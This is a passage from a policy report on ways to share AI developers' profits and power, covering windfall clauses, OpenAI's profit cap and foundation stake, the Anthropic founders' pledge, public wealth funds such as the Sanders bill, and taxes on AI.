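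| Separation of models from applications | More goes to independent application companies | Developers and application companies separately |
| Rate regulation | More goes to customers | The developer, within any standards the regulator sets |

Competition protects people who can take their money elsewhere. In the earlier example, the landlord who wanted an agent to find tenants too ill to move could choose among four developers, and might pick the one whose model was least likely to refuse. The tenants are not customers of any of these developers. A developer that trained its model to refuse could lose the landlord's business, so more competition might lead to models that give less weight to the interests of everyone except the paying customer.

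Antitrust law can still help such people when they are customers in another market. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to many landlords based on their competitors' private data. RealPage settled in November 2025 and agreed to limit its use of such data. The settlement protected tenants from landlords who set rents together through one program, but would not protect them from a single landlord whose agent raised sick tenants' rents.

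## Windfall clauses and profit caps

A windfall clause is a binding promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. It would take money from a dominant developer's owners, which antitrust law rarely does, but it would leave them in charge of the models. No leading developer appears to have signed one. OpenAI had something similar, a cap on its investors' returns, and removed it in 2025.

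### What a winner would owe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the details at Oxford in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would sign a contract with a distributor, the body that would later spend the money. It would sign before anyone knew which company, if any, would make enormous profits, so the promise would cost little at the time.

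The amount owed depends on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output. A fixed dollar threshold would become too low if AI made the world economy much larger. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below as an illustration. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars, at today's output of $110 trillion | Share the company gives away |
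|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits of 2% of world output would earn $2.2 trillion today and owe:

(0% × $110 billion) + (1% × $990 billion) + (20% × $1,100 billion) ≈ $230 billion

The company's payment under the clause would equal 0.209% of world output and about 10% of its profit. Shared equally, it would give everyone in the world $28 a year. If it went only to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive almost $290, a large sum for someone living on less than $3 a day. O'Keefe and colleagues hope the clause could insure people whom AI makes unemployable, but at these rates it could do so only in very poor countries.

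The rates also take little from profits below the 1% line. A company that reached this report's threshold for unprecedented income, $650 billion a year, would owe $5.4 billion, less than 1% of its profit. Nvidia, with annualized operating income of $310 billion, would owe about $2 billion, and no model developer would owe anything.

Because the clause assesses each company separately, a few winners could together pay far less than a single winner would. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, with a 30% profit margin, four companies would each make $3 trillion in profit, for a combined 1.8% of world output. None would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe $93 billion. One company with the same total profit would owe $1.1 trillion.

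### Reasons to sign, and the law

Signing a windfall clause could help a company recruit, since some AI researchers care how their employer behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than those with a poor one, though a promise about remote profits would probably have a smaller effect. They also think governments would be less likely to seize or heavily tax a company that had promised to share its gains. These benefits would begin at once, even if the payments never came due.

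"The Windfall Clause" estimates the cost of signing such a clause for a hypothetical company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in 2010 dollars. If the company earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost of signing in 2019 is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

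The cost of signing rises steeply as a windfall becomes more likely and closer. With a 10% chance of the same payments starting in ten years, the same method gives a cost of $170 billion, more than 250 times as much. A company is therefore most willing to sign when a windfall seems unlikely and distant. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive for this reason, and the developers have become much more valuable since.

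The legal argument for a windfall clause also depends on a low expected cost. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest but courts give them wide discretion. Gifts to charity must be "reasonable", and courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A company in the clause's 20% bracket could exceed that limit.

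O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that did not make them excessive pay in 2005.

The comparison is reasonable for a company that signs early. Directors who signed away $170 billion in expected value today would find the decision harder to defend in court. Anthropic and OpenAI would have more freedom to sign than most companies, because they are public benefit corporations.

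### Could the clause make the race safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine whether sharing the prize would make developers more careful. They extend Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model of an AI race. Each developer has a capability, which measures how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins.

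In the model, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Without a disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". If *e* is 1, a developer considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two developers, the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than its rival's, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing less than *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − 0.2 to the rival, and losing is worth 0.5 × *s*. If *s* is above 0.4, the rival prefers to cut safety and win. The leader therefore chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

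Now suppose both have promised to give away half the prize, and both regard the donated half as worth 80% of what it would be worth to them as their own profit. With no disaster, winning is worth 0.9 and losing 0.65. The rival has less to gain by taking risks, so the leader can raise its safety until:

0.9 × (*s* − 0.2) = 0.65 × *s*, which gives *s* = 0.72

If the leader and its rival both sign an agreement that the winner will give away half its prize, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. Both gain by signing, as the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the rival's from 0.20 to 0.47.

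Bova and colleagues find that developers often gain from signing even before they know who is ahead, and that their reasons to sign usually become stronger as the race becomes more dangerous. They also find that developers rarely want to leave once they learn their positions.

These results depend heavily on the size of the donation. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates, a company whose profit equals 2% of world output would donate about 10% of that profit. A 10% donation raises the leader's safety in the example from 0.40 to only 0.44.

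The model also assumes that there is a single winner, that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that the winner keeps its promise. Its clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, including, in practice, the Chinese developers. The finding that developers rarely want to leave the agreement applies only until the race is decided. After that, a developer that had won safely would be richer if it kept the money.

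### Getting out of the promise

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, wrote a critique in 2020 that O'Keefe later published as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike imagines a company with annual profits of $11 trillion and argues that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. If the people who drafted the contract had a budget of $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike could find no legal battle with a comparable ratio. When McDonald's sued two activists over a leaflet in 1990, it allegedly spent several million dollars against their £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

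The $10 trillion figure is too high under O'Keefe and colleagues' rates. At today's world output, a company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion, so it would not spend more than that to avoid paying. That is still 200,000 times the drafters' budget.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that the recipients would have just as much reason to spend money enforcing the clause, if they could raise the money. A commenter on the post added that extra lawyers make little difference beyond a certain point. O'Keefe suggests having only one or a few recipients, so that someone has a strong reason to sue, and making the developer pay the legal costs of anyone who enforces the clause. He would also turn the promise into a security that investors can hold, like a bond.

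These answers work well against a company with many lawyers, but not against one that can ignore a court or have the law changed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A windfall clause therefore works only if someone can overrule the dominant supplier, contrary to the fourth premise.

Even a court willing to enforce the clause might lack a good remedy. Suppose a developer breaks the contract before it has earned a windfall, by licensing its most promising model to a company that never signed. Under English law, damages would depend on how likely the lost payments were, and a judge who considered them too speculative might award nothing. A court can instead order a company to do what it promised, but English courts won't do so if the other side gave nothing in return. A distributor would have a stronger case if it paid something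 for the promise and received a right to shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order the delivery of something unique.

The company could also keep the contract and shrink its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues have answers to the simplest tricks:

| Trick | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Book the profit in a subsidiary | The clause covers the whole group's combined profit |
| Pay it out as dividends first | Companies can pay dividends only from what is left after their debts, including this one |
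| Sell the AI to a company that has not signed | The sale price counts as profit, so the clause applies to it |

The third answer is the weakest, because a company could sell early and cheaply to a buyer with the same shareholders.

A company could also reduce what it owes by delaying profits, because the illustrative clause treats each year separately. A company whose profits equaled 2% of world output in one year and nothing in the next would owe $230 billion. If it moved half the profit into the second year, it would owe less than $20 billion in total. Averaging profits over several years would prevent this.

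Earnings that a company spends before they become profit are harder for a windfall clause to capture. In the 20% bracket, an extra dollar spent on research costs the owners only 80 cents, because the clause would have taken the rest. A developer that put everything into research and computing could owe nothing while its lead grew. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on market value, which is harder for a company to reduce without angering its shareholders. But a company might then have to pay in a year when it had no profits.

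### Shareholders' money in managers' hands

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks (2023) argues that the clause would benefit managers at shareholders' expense. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that has promised to give away half its profits. The clause cuts the executive's share of the profits from 10% to 5%, but the executive may also decide who gets another 50%. The executive couldn't spend that money on themselves but could use it to fund many political causes. Winning the AI race might then be more attractive, and losing to an executive with opposite politics would be worse.

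In Bova and colleagues' model, a windfall clause improves safety, but the model assumes that all developers value the donations equally. The benefit would disappear if the winner valued the donations as much as its own profit and the losers disliked them as much as they dislike the winner's profit, because everyone's payoffs would then be the same as without a clause.

One reader replied that O'Keefe and colleagues' sample designs send the money to an independent trust. Larks answered that no company was known to have set up a binding trust of this kind, and that managers would greatly influence its design. Larks proposes naming the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every company, which would largely meet the objection. An equal cash payment to every person, for example, would leave the winner's managers nothing to decide, though it would be hard to carry out.

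### OpenAI's cap and the Anthropic founders' pledge

In 2019 OpenAI, until then only a nonprofit, created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The company negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected lower multiples in later rounds. The caps were reportedly due to rise by 20% a year from 2025 (*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*), which would have doubled them about every four years.

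This cap could have taken effect long before OpenAI's profits reached 1% of world output. But it was part of the investors' contracts, which the parties could agree to change. In May 2025 Sam Altman announced that everyone would hold ordinary stock instead. He wrote in a letter that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of many good AI companies (OpenAI, 2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most work.) He also said that access to more capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier (Fortune, 2025).

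Altman's first reason is not strong by itself, because capping early investors' returns at 100 times their investment mattered mainly if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. If competition kept its profits modest, those investors would never reach the cap. But competition does make it harder for a capped company to raise money, because investors can choose an uncapped rival. A windfall clause would have the same problem if only some companies signed it.

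Under the new structure, completed in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps added up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit received nothing until investors had reached them:

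| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any extra shares |

The change leaves the Foundation better off in ordinary outcomes, but it loses the most in the extreme ones for which Bostrom and O'Keefe designed the windfall clause. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares the deal to a mugging in which the mugger demands all of someone's money and settles for half. He argues that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. This criticism is fair if OpenAI was likely to exceed its caps by a wide margin, which nobody knew in 2025.

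The OpenAI Foundation's equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of that value. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation has approved another $1 billion in grants over the past eight months. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that it plans to spend $25 billion, at first on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. The Foundation can therefore hold a large claim on OpenAI's income for years before much of that money reaches anyone else.

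Anthropic's co-founders have all personally pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Amodei's January 2026 essay. The pledge covers only the founders' shares, so if the seven of them owned 10% of the company, 8% of its value would go to charity and the other shareholders would keep theirs. Unlike a windfall clause, the pledge applies even if Anthropic's profits never become extreme.

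| Commitment | What is binding | Who can change it | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause, as proposed | A contract with the distributor | The company and the distributor together | The distributor, under rules set in advance |
| OpenAI's cap, 2019–2025 | Contracts with each investor | OpenAI and its investors, which removed it | The nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Ownership of shares, which must serve its charitable mission | The Foundation's board, under the supervision of two states' attorneys general | The Foundation's board, which includes Altman |
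| Anthropic founders' pledge | A public promise, with no known contract behind it | Each founder | Each founder |

The founders could make their pledge enforceable by signing a contract or transferring shares to a charity now. The group Founders Pledge already lets entrepreneurs make a binding promise to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their companies.

### The Windfall Trust and the question of control

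O'Keefe and colleagues left open who should distribute the money. The Windfall Trust, a newer organisation, began as an attempt to answer that question. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a body whose assets would belong to all of humanity. This body would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and then steadily raise the minimum. At the rates above, a company earning 2% of world output could pay for only the very beginning of such a scheme.

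The Windfall Trust has since widened its work to public policy, which seems sensible because no company has offered it a windfall. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* collects possible responses to economic disruption for governments, few of which have specific plans. Jason, a product manager who proposed a successor to the windfall clause, observes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the original has mostly gone unused.

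Even a perfectly enforced windfall clause would change who receives the income but not who decides how the models are used. Anthropic's founders, for instance, could give away their entire economic stake and still keep their majority of the votes on general shareholder matters.

Promising to share windfall profits could also make a developer harder for governments to overrule. O'Keefe and colleagues say signatories could benefit because people who expect payments may press their governments not to interfere with the company. A government that wanted to restrict a dangerous model could then face opposition from those people.

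A clause could give the trust some control over the company. It could require the company to pay in voting shares, so that the trust's votes grew with the company's profits, or to get the trust's consent before changing its models' published rules. Owners would give up much more by signing, so fewer would sign. The choice of trustees would also matter far more. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the public elect some of those who distribute the money, and giving individuals a right to challenge their decisions in court. Trustees with a say over the models would need at least as much supervision.

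The OpenAI Foundation already has both money and control. It chooses the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a product. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that OpenAI must also give the attorneys general of Delaware and California 21 days' notice before it restricts the Foundation's rights. But when the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is an obvious counterexample, although it was soon reversed.

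## Public ownership, public funds and taxes

Governments can acquire shares in AI developers or tax them, rather than wait for them to volunteer their profits. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 would change who receives the income from AI but not what the models are for. A few could change both, because they would give the public votes in the companies or attach conditions to public money.

### Five proposals

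| Proposal | What the public owns | Who votes the shares | Who gets the money | If AI profits prove small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The whole company | The government | The treasury | Taxpayers have overpaid and must cover any losses |
| Minority stake | Part of a company, such as 5% or 10% | The government, or nobody if the shares carry no votes | The treasury | Taxpayers lose whatever they paid for the shares |
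| Fund that pays dividends | Shares in AI companies, or in companies of all kinds | The fund's managers | Citizens or the public budget | The payments shrink |
| Public competitor or computing service | Data centres, models or both | Nobody, because the government appoints the directors | Customers, through lower prices | Taxpayers cover the costs, but the service still works |
| Tax on profits or rents | Nothing | Private shareholders | The treasury | There is little revenue |

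Proposals often combine public ownership, public funds and taxes. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants to use a tax to give a public fund a 50% stake in the leading AI companies.

Full nationalisation would be the most expensive option. Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth $3 trillion in November 2026, about 9% of annual US GDP, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. A government can also take over a company's management without taking ownership. The United States did this with its railways from December 1917 to March 1920, and guaranteed the owners roughly their pre-war income. The government decided what the trains carried during the war, and lost more than $1 billion.

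### A 10% stake and a 10% tax

Several developers have a high market value and no profit. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and that xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Suppose a developer like these is worth $1 trillion. One government receives 10% of its shares for nothing, without votes. Another adds a 10% tax on its profits. Leaving other taxes aside, they would receive:

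| What happens next | 10% non-voting stake | 10% profit tax |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its value but makes no profit | $100 billion on paper, and no cash unless the government sells | Nothing |
| It earns $80 billion a year and pays it all out | $8 billion a year | $8 billion a year |
| It spends all its income on research and chips, and triples in value | Shares worth $300 billion | Nothing, if it can deduct the spending |
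| It issues 25% more shares, then earns and pays out $80 billion a year | $6.4 billion a year | $8 billion a year |
| It loses 90% of its value | Shares worth $10 billion | Nothing |

The stake works better than the tax when a company keeps reinvesting, which a developer could also do to avoid paying under a windfall clause. The tax works better when a company keeps issuing shares.

The owners lose about the same amount whether a government takes a stake or taxes the profits. A share is worth the profits its owner can expect, so if investors believed the tax would last, the company's value would fall by about $100 billion when the tax passed. But a government with a stake could sell it immediately, while a government relying on the tax would have to wait for profits that might never come.

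Fortune likens a stake in such unprofitable companies to a bailout. The comparison is fair if the government pays for new shares, because the company receives the cash. A company receives no money for donated shares, though it may receive other favours.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would take half the shares of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, including sales of data centre services and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days. Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than four could belong to the same party.

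*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sanders's Senate office, estimates that an annual dividend of 5% could pay every American more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. Paying out that much would leave none of the dividend for the health care, education and housing that the bill is also meant to support.

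The fund would also need cash to pay the dividend, and fast-growing AI companies pay little or nothing to shareholders. If it sold 5% of its shares every year to raise the money, its holding would fall from 50% of each company to 30% in ten years, and it would give up control.

The press release also says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI values fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if they lost half their value, the payments would also halve.

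Even at the start, owning half of the shares might not give the Treasury control. Anthropic's founders, for example, hold their voting majority through a single share. The bill would take an exact proportion of every kind of share, but it is unclear how the Treasury could take half of one share. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional.

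### OpenAI's 5% and the other offers

In April 2026 OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The proposal left open where the money would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points to Sam Altman's older idea that companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. Even companies without profits could contribute this way. If the fund kept every share, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28 years.

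Altman has since offered less. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described talks about giving the government a stake in OpenAI, with the aim of getting other developers to give up similar stakes. Tom's Hardware put the stake at 5% and found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part. At OpenAI's November valuation, 5% is worth $62.5 billion, or a one-time gift of about $180 per American.

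The offer became public days after the government had delayed the release of GPT-5.6. Sebastian Mallaby, on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, suspects that Altman wanted to show investors that the government would steer contracts to OpenAI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make money. Neither can know Altman's motives, but giving the government a stake would serve all of these purposes.

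Anthropic would wait longer before sharing ownership. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out different policies for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level. At 5%, it would open government-backed investment accounts to more people and let those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. It reserves national wealth funds, other ways of sharing equity and basic income for unprecedented unemployment. The weakness of this order is that if profits rose before jobs disappeared, the public would acquire its shares only after they had become expensive and workers had lost much of their bargaining power. Anthropic does say governments should watch wages and labour's share of income as well as unemployment.

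None of these plans has become law. President Trump said in June that he would look into a public stake in AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, savings accounts for children. Sanders introduced his bill without cosponsors. Trump had ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that none existed. By late October, Hornstein expected some large public pension funds to profit from the AI boom long before any of these proposals took effect (*An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*).

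### What oil has that AI lacks

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as precedents. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion, and the government plans to spend about 3% of it a year, or roughly $11,000 per Norwegian, on public services rather than cheques. The fund's money came mainly from a 78% tax on oil profits and from the state's own shares in oil fields. Companies kept drilling because Norway lets them deduct their costs and refunds the tax value of their losses. In effect, the state holds a 78% non-voting stake and pays 78% of the costs.

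Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties. The state's fund has more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's fund would have only about $20,600 per American but would aim to pay the same amount. Alaska pays no more than that because it spends most of what it withdraws from its fund on the state budget. The dividend is also not guaranteed, and the governor cut it roughly in half in 2016.

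Norway could tax oil profits at 78% because companies could not move the North Sea oil fields to another country. An AI developer can copy a model abroad within hours, and its foreign subsidiaries can own the rights to the model and collect the profits. Sanders's bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. This would prevent a company from avoiding the tax by changing only its legal address, but it would not prevent investors from putting their next $10 billion into a developer in another country.

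AI data centres and power lines are hard to move once built. Companies also cannot move their customers, so a country can tax sales to its own residents wherever the seller is based. But such taxes can provoke retaliation. Canada cancelled its 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Oil also belonged to the state before any company arrived. Sanders argues that AI is similar because developers trained it on humanity's collective knowledge. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, replies that technology companies differ greatly from the industries behind existing wealth funds. The training data give the public some claim, but they don't justify a share of 50% rather than 5%. Most of the people who wrote the data were also not American, and their countries would receive nothing.

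### The government as a shareholder

The American government has been buying stakes in companies more often. By the summer of 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 announced stakes worth $26.7 billion in total. The largest is in Intel. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for almost 10% of the chipmaker, mostly with unspent money from a 2022 law that subsidised chip factories. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

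Even so, the stake changed how officials behaved. Mallaby recounts a New York Times report that Lutnick called Elon Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and other executives to ask them to include Intel when they bought chips. Intel's share price rose by almost 400% within a year, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion. Mallaby doubts that taxpayers benefit from this gain, because the government doesn't intend to sell the stake. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit also argue that only Congress can authorise the government to own part of a listed company.

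If the government owned part of OpenAI, similar calls to hospitals and banks could help OpenAI win the market. A public stake in one developer could therefore help bring about the dominance that people want to prevent. Equal stakes in all developers would largely avoid this.

Earlier government stakes were larger but temporary. In the financial crisis of 2008–09 the US government took about 60% of General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG, and it had sold both stakes by the end of 2013. It lost about $11 billion on General Motors and made about $23 billion on AIG. Both companies were close to collapse, and Congress had authorised the rescue money. Leading AI developers can still raise money from private investors, so the government would have to justify a stake as a way to share their gains or control what they do.

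### Public power and public conditions

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is the best American example of a public competitor. Congress created it in 1933 to control floods and supply electricity in a poor region. Its households paid 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 they used each month and less for the rest, while the national average was about 5.5 cents. Supporters used its prices as a yardstick for private utilities, though TVA had the advantage of public money and paid no ordinary taxes. It now supplies electricity to about 10 million people.

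A public developer could offer a similar yardstick. Trying to lead would cost more than $10 billion a year, but staying six months behind the leaders would cost much less, as fast followers have shown. In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a public supercomputer. California has begun planning a public computing service for researchers and start-ups.

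Goldstein and Salib argue that intervening in today's competitive market, including by creating a public competitor, could raise prices and slow innovation in the long run. A public model would probably not lower prices much while private companies behind the leaders give their models away. It would be more useful as insurance, giving customers an alternative if those companies stopped. Britain's public investment is too small to provide this. The £500 million fund for AI start-ups that Britain launched in 2026 is less than the projected cost of training a single leading model in 2027.

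Governments can also support private companies in return for promises. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after criticism. A guarantee that lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9% to 5% would save the company $4 billion a year, but taxpayers could owe the whole $100 billion if the company failed.

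In Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), Tom Wheeler compares such support with railway subsidies. The federal government gave railway companies about 130 million acres, an area almost as large as France, and lent some of them money for 30 years. In return it demanded low rates for its own freight and passengers, but nothing for the farmers who bought land along the lines. In towns with only one railway, a short shipment could cost twice as much per ton as a longer one between cities with competing lines. Congress did not ban such discrimination until 1887, 25 years after the first Pacific railway act.

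Wheeler wants public money for AI to "finance access, not empires". Subsidised computing would have to be open to everyone on fair terms, data would have to be portable between systems, and companies could not favour their own products when distributing AI. He is right that a government should set these conditions before it pays, when it has the most bargaining power. The conditions would help businesses that compete with large AI companies, but they would not affect what the models do for the customers who get access.

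### Taxing AI without taxing its use

Taxes become more important if AI replaces workers, because governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) finds that taxes on consumption could replace much of the revenue from wage taxes at first. If owners of AI companies spent their profits on houses and yachts, the government could tax the purchases, no matter where the companies reported the profits.

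That would stop working if autonomous AI systems came to own and use most resources. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood compare taxation to harvesting a forest. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people value income today over income later. Suppose AI systems own $10 trillion of assets that grow by 10% a year, and the government takes 3% of the total each year. People receive $300 billion in the first year, and the assets still grow by about 7%.

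For the nearer future, *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other goods and services. A tax on an AI companion falls on the person who uses it, while a tax on AI that designs drugs makes those drugs more expensive to develop.

A tax on tokens would discourage AI use. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, see a similar problem with a tax on training compute, which would discourage the work that improves models. They also note that the aims of slowing AI and raising money conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax. A tax on windfall profits would not discourage use, but those profits are hard to identify and may be years away.

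Electricity use is easier to measure. In May, Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2026) published her proposal to tax the energy that AI data centres use. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a developer that used 3 gigawatts all year would pay about $263 million, less than 0.4% of Anthropic's current revenue. Data centres can't easily move to avoid the tax, but a developer that was losing money would pay as much as a profitable one. In August, Senator Ron Wyden proposed a tax on data centres themselves, which would exempt equipment from before 2024 for all but the largest companies (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

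Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more heavily in general. Such a tax would work even if the profit went to chipmakers or to the companies that use AI. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. Gordon and Patel cite scenarios by the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in which AI lowers projected debt three decades from now by 39 to 49 percentage points. The largest reduction comes when workers lose jobs and the gains go to the rich. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below today's level.

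Amodei supports progressive taxation, either in general or aimed at AI companies. In January, he warned other billionaires that if they didn't support a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". In June, he added in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. His support matters because he would pay such taxes himself. But he leaves open the rates and the design, which most of the disagreement is about.

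### Four objections

The most serious objection to nationalisation is that a government that owned the leading developer would control its models as well as the police and the army. The June 2026 withdrawal illustrates this risk. Supporters of public ownership reply that independent trustees could manage what the public owns. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, even expect public stakes to bring civic benefits. A Hoover Institution essay, however, identifies independent management as the main difficulty, ahead of accumulating the money.

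TVA shows how hard that is. The president nominates its directors and the Senate confirms them, much as with Sanders's commissioners. President Trump dismissed two of them in 2020 in a dispute over outsourcing and executive pay. He dismissed three more in 2025, which left the board for months without enough members to make major decisions. Canada protects its national pension fund better, because Parliament can't change the main rules without the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, which must contain two-thirds of the population.

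Public ownership can also discourage a government from regulating. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help that company grow. This conflict of interest would be much larger under Sanders's bill. A safety rule that lowered AI companies' values by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion and each American about $100 a year. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reports that the academics Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier would instead regulate AI as governments regulate airlines and drug companies.

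The government already has a similar interest, because it takes 21% of every company's taxable profit. But that tax applies to AI developers' customers too. If a safety rule or a price cut moved $10 billion of profit from OpenAI to its customers, the tax would raise the same amount, while a stake in OpenAI would lose value. Norway avoids most of the conflict by investing its oil money abroad, in thousands of companies. A fund that owned small stakes in companies across the economy would have less reason to protect AI developers.

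Public ownership may also slow innovation. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that bringing the government into the boardroom would deprive customers of new products. The threshold in Sanders's bill is a clearer problem. A start-up that needs $100 million and has a 10% chance of being worth $2 billion has an expected value of $200 million, so investors may fund it. If the government will take half once sales reach $200 million, the expected value to investors falls to $100 million and they expect no profit. The bill could therefore protect the companies that already lead. Taking shares from those companies once would do less harm, because they have already made their investments, but only if investors believed it would not happen again. A tax like Norway's, under which the state bears part of the costs, would do less harm still.

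The last objection is that a fund for Americans would exclude about 96% of the world's population. It would not help a translator in Kenya who lost work to an American model. In principle, other governments could buy shares in listed developers, tax AI sales to their residents or receive part of an American fund's income. If Sanders's fund gave a tenth of its $350 billion dividend to the 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $44 a year.

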